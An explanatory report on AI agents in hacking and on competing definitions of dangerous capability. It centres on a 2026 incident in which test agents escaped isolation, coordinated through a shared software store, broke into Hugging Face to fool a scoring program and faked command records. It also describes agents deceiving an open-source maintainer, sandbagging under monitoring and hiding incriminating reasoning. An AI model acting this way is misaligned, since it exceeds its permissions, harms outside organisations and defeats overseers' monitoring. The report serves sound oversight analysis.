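The 5% is made up, but it shows that even fairly inattentive defenders could prevent most of the successes. AISI accordingly says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But the tests may also understate what models can do, because performance was still improving when the agents reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and a determined attacker could pay for more.

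Anthropic considered Mythos so dangerous that it started an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Some sceptics thought the company had exaggerated how exceptional the model was, pointing out that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's publicity, but a second company having such a model is no reason to worry less.

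### Agents that walk into traps

Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3, thinks the laboratory results are misleading. He told Big Technology that the models work well in simulated networks but are "not good at all in networks that are actively fighting back."

Antani's evidence comes from decoys. A defender might leave a file of fake passwords where an intruder is likely to look, and opening it sets off an alarm. In Horizon3's research, expert human hackers fell for decoys 37% of the time and AI agents 92% of the time. Antani says that in about 90% of cases the agent wrote that the file might be a trap. An agent can evidently produce the right warning and then fail to act on it, which resembles the brittle reasoning models show on puzzles.

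These figures come from Horizon3, which sells products for testing defences, in an interview it sponsored. The result is still plausible, because attackers seldom face consequences for opening everything on the networks where models practise. It suggests that AISI's tests overstate what an agent could do unnoticed against a careful defender.

It is less reassuring about everyone else. If 92% of agents set off an alarm, someone who can cheaply attack a thousand networks would still get past the decoys in about 80 of them. An alarm is also useful only if somebody acts on it. Antani says that decoys had largely gone out of fashion, so many networks have none.

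Antani doesn't dismiss the danger. He says attackers can now exploit a flaw much sooner after its fix comes out, and he calls this a real advance. The American government lists flaws that attackers are known to be using, and he says half of them are still unfixed two months after the warning. A company that hasn't installed the fix is closer to AISI's simulated network than to Horizon3's.

### Spies, thieves and beginners

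In November 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed report of agents being used in a large real hacking operation. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. It also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check them. Anthropic sells the model and may have reason to exaggerate its abilities, but it also disclosed these errors and the low success rate.

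Ordinary criminals seem to have got much less out of AI in those years. Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented a study of cybercrime forums from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*, the forums advertised many "dark AI" products supposedly made for crime, but these had little impact. Many would-be criminals eagerly tried ChatGPT and Claude, but most lacked the basic skills to use them effectively for crime. AI helped mainly with the dull administration and simple programming that any small business needs.

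Collier's findings and Anthropic's report are compatible. A state's hackers, unlike beginners on a forum, know what to ask for and can recognise a made-up result. On this evidence, AI in 2025 mostly helped people who were already competent. But Collier's study ends before the models of 2026 appeared. At the same conference, Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, described the 32-step attack as the work of "a system that hacked" rather than a model answering a question about hacking.

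Reports of criminals using agents became common during 2026. In August, Satter reported for Reuters that Russian-speaking hackers had used Cursor, a commercial programming assistant, to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. In September, Gambit, the security company that had investigated that case, described a larger attack that used AI agents, hit 25 companies and led to the theft of at least 600,000 credit cards, according to HuffPost Greece.

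The best-documented case became public on 19 October. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had been watching a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave agents a list of targets and left the rest to them. From 25 September the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and got into more than 100. Fagerland estimated that the computing cost about $5,000.

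That works out at about $4 for each site attacked and $50 for each one breached. The agents breached about 8% of the sites, which is clearly enough when an attempt costs $4. Mythos Preview had a much higher success rate in AISI's test, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, since this hacker used other models and the agents started outside the sites they attacked.

The damage was modest where companies described it. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) relays their statements to Reuters, which had identified some of the targets. Deere, which makes farm machinery, said it had no indication that the intruders had seen sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, said the intruders had reached only a separate site with product support information. A breach of more than 100 companies therefore doesn't mean that a hacker controlled that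 many.

Fagerland could watch all this because the hacker had left his control panel open to the internet. NorForge found more than 20 such panels that were probably in criminal use. We can learn a lot from them about careless criminals but nothing about careful ones, who may be fewer but are probably more skilled. Fagerland considered this hacker's methods amateurish, which suggests that some of the beginners in Collier's study might get further today. We can't be sure, because nobody knows how many sites he would have breached without agents.

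In November, the security company CloudSek reported that a group linked to Kazakhstan had used an agent to steal more than 2,000 documents about Tajikistan's national security. According to Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*, a Serbian report, the hackers gave instructions, and the agent planned the steps, wrote the programs, ran them and kept records. Kurir stresses that the agent followed these orders and did not itself decide to attack a government.

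People also chose the targets in the other criminal cases. The danger there is misuse, in which the agent supplies skill and persistence.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. In July 2026, the company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must exploit it to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It started tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others and from the internet.

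Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI states in its report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents with such tasks looked for a way around them, and some found they could leave messages for each other in the store from which they all fetched software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own programs on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator access to one group of machines.

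*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about a scoring program so that they could fool it. Early reports said they were after the answers to the test, but within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scoring program would check *how* they got the answer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had given the scoring program as a reason in their written reasoning.

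OpenAI wasn't using a scoring program that checked this. The agents could have handed in their answers and received full marks. Instead, a misunderstanding led them to carry out one of the most serious intrusions on record. People who think models lack good judgement can fairly cite this case, but the bad judgement made the agents more destructive.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided the data and could remove confidential details. They also had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they found several errors in those agents' work. A model produced the count of reasons, and nobody checked it closely. The basic facts are better supported because OpenAI's report agrees with them, even though OpenAI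 had good reason to prefer a milder story.

The break-in partly makes up for what AISI's tests leave out, since Hugging Face was a working company with its own defences. The agents got far into its systems. Hugging Face noticed them and locked them out on 13 July, but most had already stopped by then. Many, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. We therefore don't know how much further the agents would have got, or whether the defenders could have stopped them if they had all kept running.

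The attack also took a great many agents. Around 95% of them ran on an internal research model, and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. An attacker with a few thousand dollars can't run tens of thousands of agents for days on the most capable unreleased model, so in that respect the attack was beyond what most criminals could do at present.

### Other tests that reached the outside world

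That month, AISI researchers ran agents through 122 attempts at hacking tasks, with some safeguards relaxed and real access to the internet. They found 19 actions outside the permitted limits, across ten of the attempts. According to Kurir, most of these involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to accept the change. When someone questioned the change, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The newsletter Risky Bulletin reports that the model also emailed malicious files to two people, but held back from some more extensive attacks. AISI stopped the tests and found no harm to real users or organisations.

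This happened at an institute that exists to test dangerous models, so inexperience is a weak explanation. But AISI found no such actions in 112 of the 122 attempts. We also can't apply the rate of 10 in 122 to agents in general, because these agents had hacking tasks and fewer safeguards than a customer's agent would have.

By mid-September, Anthropic had also admitted to four intrusions by its agents and Meta to one, Futrelle reported. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also hit RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers worldwide. The researchers who discovered this said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal passwords and the like, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". HuffPost Greece reports that an OpenAI agent also got into the database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal test and reached non-public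 files.

ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* points out that Anthropic's agents got onto the internet because of a "miscommunication" with a testing partner, without having to break out of anything. Once online, they still broke into real organisations. So these cases are better evidence of what agents do with an open connection than of how well they escape.

### Was it negligence?

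Many security professionals blamed OpenAI rather than a runaway machine. Martin Boone, a security researcher, said the incident looked like human error and that an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet, according to Origo's Hungarian report *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026). Jake Williams, another security specialist, argued that a model able to do these things was never fully isolated. Dan Guido, founder of the security company Trail of Bits, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", as Dandotia reports in *When the agent escapes*.

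OpenAI's later report strengthened their case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as a series of signals that the company missed or didn't act on.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Reached the internet during training and left each other messages | A team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Probed the company's internal network | Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
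| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software store after gaining administrator's powers over it | Took the store offline, blocked the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got out through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day |

Negligence explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, why the attack went on for days, and why OpenAI learned of the break-in so late. Sources told Reuters that the company noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Lapses of this sort later led Narayanan and Kapoor to admit they had trusted companies too much.

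But weak security doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. The practitioners' account takes it for granted that they would, and most software doesn't do that. OpenAI closed one way out on 5 and 6 July, and by 9 July an agent had found another. Blocking one flaw at a time evidently wasn't enough, though Boone's advice to cut the connection altogether would have closed both routes.

### Was the software just following its objective?

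Some commentators find both the agents and the alarm about them less mysterious than they seem. Dray Agha, of the security company Huntress, told Live Science (*Why is AI going on a hacking spree?*) that the public should see such incidents as "software optimization gone wrong". He compared the agents to a literal-minded intern who breaks the law to finish a spreadsheet faster. Antonino Vaccaro, who teaches business ethics at IESE, and ITPro share Dignum's view that software has only the objectives people give it. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, agrees that there was no malice but still blames OpenAI, arguing that a company that can't contain such systems probably shouldn't build them.

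This explains very well which agents went wrong. The 198 tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with a task they could do mostly just did it. A human attacker with a grudge against Hugging Face wouldn't show that pattern.

The explanation is wrong if "objective" means the instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. An agent that took them literally would not have tried anything else. The agents also referred to these limits. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where HF stands for Hugging Face.

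The explanation is much better if "objective" means whatever training rewarded, whether or not anyone intended it. OpenAI found several cases in which it had rewarded such behaviour by accident. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a positive score. Agents also tampered with their surroundings without authorisation more often as one of the training runs used to produce the research model went on.

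Agha's comparison turned out to be almost literally true. OpenAI reports that on 8 May, during training, an agent completing a spreadsheet needed files from the internet, which it couldn't reach, so it tried to break into the software store to get them. The attempt failed. The agent had been given an ordinary office task, so a request to hack something can't explain its behaviour.

### Were the agents' aims at fault?

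Ajeya Cotra gives the most weight to what the agents were trying to achieve. She had expected that a few agents would have separately escaped and looked for answers. She was alarmed by how many cooperated, how far they went to undermine the scoring, and how hard they worked to disguise what they had done.

Her reading best explains what the agents did after they discovered the messages. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many mentioned that the attack was outside the task or ethically doubtful, but this seldom changed what they did. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a person.

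Some agents gave up their own chance of success to get information that only other agents could use. They ended their runs early or risked breaking the program they were supposed to attack. This is evidence against the idea that each agent simply maximised its own score, but it isn't decisive, because some of these agents had reasoned that their own attempt was already spoiled, and OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases.

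About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Those Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious attempts, though well-hidden ones would have been harder to find. In their written reasoning, the agents always meant to fool the automatic scoring, never people. This counts against the most frightening interpretation, that the agents were hiding from their makers.

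Some agents showed signs of restraint. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked whether it should email a stranger to get access to some data, and a third told it not to because that would be manipulating a real person. These cases were rare, but they suggest that training had instilled some limits that held even during the attack.

Cotra also predicts that future agents could set up and maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. The July incident makes this easier to imagine but doesn't establish it, even if her account of what went wrong is right. The agents wrote their plans in plain words and moved on from Hugging Face when it didn't help their scores.

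### How the explanations fit together

These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, which is what Agha means by optimisation gone wrong and Cotra by bad aims. The agents then faced impossible tasks, and OpenAI left them a way out and didn't act on the alarms. OpenAI accepts most of this. It calls the agents' behaviour misaligned, but says it arose in an "outlier scenario" with an unusual combination of causes.

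The disagreement matters for what companies should do next. If negligence was the main cause, better isolation solves most of the problem. But according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the outside researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

For tests, the practitioners have the stronger case, because a test machine can often do without the internet, and disconnecting a machine is much easier than correcting what a model has learned. Most customers can't use that remedy, because they buy an agent to read their email, search the web and change their files. So outside the laboratory, more depends on how the agent tends to behave and whether it is monitored.

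OpenAI built a new test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. The figure is the company's own and apparently describes a favourable case, but it is good evidence that agents in tests without safeguards behave worse than the ones people buy.

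A hundredfold reduction would still leave some attacks if enough agents were running. It would reduce 700 attackers to seven, and at Hugging Face a single agent found working passwords and shared them with the rest.

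## What counts as a dangerous capability?

Researchers, companies and lawmakers use at least six tests to decide whether a model is dangerous, and a single result can pass some of them and fail the rest. Two people can agree on every fact about the Hugging Face break-in and still disagree about whether the models behind it are dangerous, if one asks whether a model has ever shown an ability that could cause a disaster and the other asks whether anyone has been seriously harmed.

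### Ability shown at least once

The most inclusive test is based on what a model can do at its best. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves on its own. Their examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

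"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous abilities, including hacking, deception, persuasion, help with weapons and long-range planning. A model can be dangerous without having all of them, because a user or a hired worker can sometimes supply what it lacks, such as a workable plan.

Testers have to work hard to draw out an ability, using better prompts, extra training and tools. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when they got it to reason step by step, so earlier tests would have underestimated it.

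The result also depends on how often the testers try. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent that succeeds 3% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in a hundred. Failure is also hard to interpret, because an agent with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 20.

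A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, but it makes a low score less reassuring.

Testing can itself cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues warned that if a test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers is badly managed, the model might actually copy itself. Three years later, the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test of hacking ability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) also called for developers to test for dangerous capabilities, but said that the methods were at an early stage and that developers couldn't yet apply them consistently to different models.

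The main objection is that the test doesn't account for what people could do without the model. A model that describes a dangerous virus accurately may look alarming even if Wikipedia describes it just as well.

### OpenAI's thresholds

Several AI companies have written thresholds for deciding which abilities require precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, if tests can measure the ability, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to prevent once under way. The danger must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools like those available in 2021.

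Three areas currently qualify, each with two thresholds.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or makes a biological one without human help when connected to equipment |
| Computer security | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction |
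| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer in 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for instance by achieving a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it requires them during development too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own thresholds, which DeepMind calls critical capability levels.

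These thresholds are more selective than the 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and now addresses it through its usage policies. The same finding, that a model out-argued elite debaters, is evidence of a dangerous capability under the 2023 list but not under OpenAI's framework.

The cut-off is also partly a matter of convenience, because an ability that nobody can measure doesn't qualify for tracking, however dangerous it might be. OpenAI lists some of these separately for further research, including the abilities to carry out a long attack without human direction and to undermine safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in involved something close to both.

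### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in computer security. It had come to this conclusion the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first of its models to be designated Critical.

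OpenAI combined automated tests with expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that Astra might have been trained on some of the material. The company therefore built a version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In the expert assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser when the browser opened a web page, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

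This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws, but weaker evidence that it meets the full definition, which refers to "many" critical systems and to flaws of every severity. OpenAI may well have more evidence than it published, but outsiders can't check how it generalized from these examples to "many" systems.

Two days after the designation, OpenAI began releasing the model. The framework allows a company to release a "Critical" model only once it has sufficient safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the most advanced security features. OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt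 in 12 got past the model itself, so the protection also depends on other software that checks requests and monitors accounts.

A more capable model may also be less inclined to misbehave. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and left them a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Astra is the more dangerous model on ability alone, but it was safer to leave unattended in these tests. Shevlane and colleagues recommend measuring a model's inclination to misbehave separately from its ability.

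Such a good result would mean little if a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. OpenAI's safety overview gives some reason for caution. It reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Investigators relied heavily on this kind of reasoning to explain what the agents did at Hugging Face.

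### Systemic risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act uses the term *systemic risk* for dangers that come from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely. They include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others. A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, names four risks for them to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; attacks on computers; and harmful manipulation.

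Persuasion thus returns to the list in Europe. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit the European code and a Californian law. The document notes that the company's own framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal limits for computing power. OpenAI can therefore apply two definitions of danger to the same model, its own and one shaped by the law.

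A computing limit is practical because a company can estimate before training whether a model will exceed it. But the computing power used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less computing power, and the figure doesn't reflect what the harness adds. The limit is therefore better for choosing which models to examine than for judging whether they are dangerous.

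### Marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about misuse depend on how much a model adds to what people could already do. They developed this idea with others in 2024, in a paper about open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the addition *marginal risk*:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it, given existing defences

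Suppose a swindler sends 10,000 fraudulent emails to a company. Its spam filter lets 100 through, and they fool 2% of the people who receive them, so there are two victims. If a language model makes the emails convincing enough to fool 4%, there are four victims, and the marginal risk is two additional victims. If the company then improves its filter so that only 50 emails arrive, the number of victims falls back to two.

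Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis into six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk and the defences against it, and looks for evidence of added risk. The analyst then asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. None of the six was enough by itself to establish that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make the studies wrong.

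They also worked through two examples of their own. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in 2024, because attackers already had tools such as fuzzers and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the risk from sexual deepfakes to be considerable. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older technology to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But the new models let someone with no special skill make pictures of a particular person, using a program that runs on a phone and that nobody can recall.

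The judgement about software flaws no longer matches the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues had found no evidence of criminals successfully using open models to search for flaws, and they assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. A model that finds unknown flaws in a well-protected browser makes that assumption doubtful. The assumption could still hold if defenders get the model first, which OpenAI says is its aim in restricting access.

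Measuring marginal risk answers the complaint about Wikipedia, but the result depends on what the model is compared with. If three companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully claim that its model adds almost nothing to what the other two offer, even though the three together may have added a great deal. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. However, its framework also lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain stricter than the other developer.

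The framework by Kapoor and colleagues also doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of or scenarios in which AI takes control, and it doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model is awkward in a case like Hugging Face. No person wanted to break into the company, so the risk of that particular attack without the agents was zero, and the marginal risk was the whole of the harm.

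### A laboratory trial with beginners

Researchers can't directly measure the harm a model might do by helping people make weapons, but they can measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do with a model than without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

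Seventy-seven of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet, with all language models blocked. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no instruction in laboratory methods. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

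Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. If we take these percentages as the risk, then

5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points,

so the models appear to have made success slightly less likely. But nine successes are too few to tell. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models that cut a beginner's chances by three quarters, and also with models that raise them from 6.6% to about 17%.

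In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned beforehand, the researchers combined the evidence from all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that models help at all is about 86%.

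The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It also supports the objection to relying on tests of ability alone, since leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In the trial, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. How useful a model seems to people who haven't tried it for the work may therefore be a poor guide to its danger.

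The trial can't rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, particularly when people add tools that automate laboratory work. A trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong sequence, might also gain more from a model than a beginner does.

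Even a precise figure for uplift wouldn't give us the marginal risk, which also depends on how many people try. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, so we expect one to succeed. An uplift of 1.4 raises the expected number of successful attacks to 1.4. If the model also encourages another 100 people to try, the expected number rises to 2.8, and most of the increase comes from the extra attempts. These numbers are invented, and no laboratory trial could supply the real ones. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as good places to stop an attacker.

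OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires nearly the same comparison that Hong and colleagues made, between beginners with a model and beginners with roughly the tools available in 2021. OpenAI says its models were approaching this threshold in June 2025, when the trial began. The trial neither confirms nor refutes that judgement, since its figure of 1.4 could justify preparing early, but five people succeeded without any model.

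### Reliability and harm that has occurred

People who depend on a system usually care how reliable it is. Lin recommends asking which concrete tasks a system can perform reliably, and stating the tools and settings behind any claim about its abilities. Marcus likewise asks for time horizons at 95% or 99% success.

Reliability is a sensible test for a hospital or a law firm, but unreliable agents can still be dangerous. The hacker's agents would have failed any reasonable standard of reliability, yet they breached about 8% of the shops they attacked. The test is more useful for measuring whether agents stay within their limits. A company that gives an agent 10,000 tasks a day should expect about ten violations daily, even if the agent respects its limits in 99.9% of tasks. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks and found that its monitoring flagged Astra for serious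 misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement, but doubling the number of tasks would bring the number of incidents back to its previous level.

Bender, Gebru and Hanna put most weight on harm that has already occurred. This test requires no forecast, and it includes people whom a threshold of thousands of deaths leaves out. It can also correct the other tests, as when the 2024 elections went better than people had expected from the quality of the fakes. Deciding what a model caused is difficult, since the same person might have done the same harm with another tool. Incident counts can also mix serious cases with trivial ones.

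The test is least suitable for a disaster that might happen only once. Under OpenAI's framework, a new kind of severe harm may require significant safeguards even if it has never happened.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the six tests to the laboratory trial, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the break-in at Hugging Face, and sexual deepfakes of real people.

| Test | Laboratory trial | Simulated network attack | Hugging Face break-in | Sexual deepfakes |
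|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability shown at least once | Unclear, since people succeeded with and without models | Yes, in up to six of ten attempts | Yes | Yes, but not of a kind that causes extreme harm |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Doesn't settle whether the models were High in biology | Suggests High, though nobody defended the network | Fits High; the actual damage was far below "severe harm" | Outside all three areas |
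| Systemic risk in EU law | A named risk, with weak evidence | A named risk | Two named risks, attacks on computers and loss of control | A rights issue, but not one of the four named risks |
| Marginal risk | Between a reduction and a moderate increase | Not measured, since no group of people tried it with and without a model | The whole harm, since no person planned the attack | Considerable, by the 2024 analysis |
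| Reliable performance | No | No | Not measured | Good enough, since a user can discard failed pictures |
| Harm that has occurred | None | None | Yes, to a company | Yes, to many individuals |

A model can stay below every OpenAI threshold even if people use it to humiliate their classmates, because the thresholds don't cover that harm. The simulated attack looks serious when judged by the tests of ability, but it has hurt nobody. People may rank the four cases differently because they disagree about which row matters most.

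More evidence would settle some of these disagreements but not others. If AISI added active defenders to its network, both a sceptic and a worried researcher would have reason to change their estimate of what an agent can do. Another hundred runs without defenders would change little for a sceptic who thinks an undefended network isn't a fair test. A second, larger laboratory trial with current models would help both sides, because they already accept uplift as relevant and disagree mainly about its size.

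The test should depend on the harm. Waiting for evidence of actual damage is reasonable when each case is small and people can repair most of it. It is a bad rule for biological weapons, where a single success could kill thousands. In that case, a demonstrated ability justifies precautions even before anyone has measured the uplift. The harm from sexual deepfakes has been visible for years, so we need neither a forecast nor a capability test for them.

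### Who sets the tests and who checks them

OpenAI writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. Under the framework, a group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders test a model if OpenAI considers outside testing necessary and finds it "available and feasible".

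OpenAI can also change the rules. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. By August 2026 Astra was close to that level, and OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, it designated Astra Critical using the definition from the 2025 version.

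Who does this work at OpenAI is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A company has a financial reason to set its thresholds high or to find that a model falls just short of them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. The Critical designation committed OpenAI to these expensive safeguards, so it is more credible than a reassuring verdict would have been. The expense doesn't make it any easier to check OpenAI's next claim that the safeguards are sufficient.

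Independent studies have limits too. The laboratory trial had an outside statistician and registered its main outcome in advance, which makes it hard to adjust the result afterwards. But it took eight weeks of laboratory work and appeared about six months later, and by then newer models had replaced those it tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

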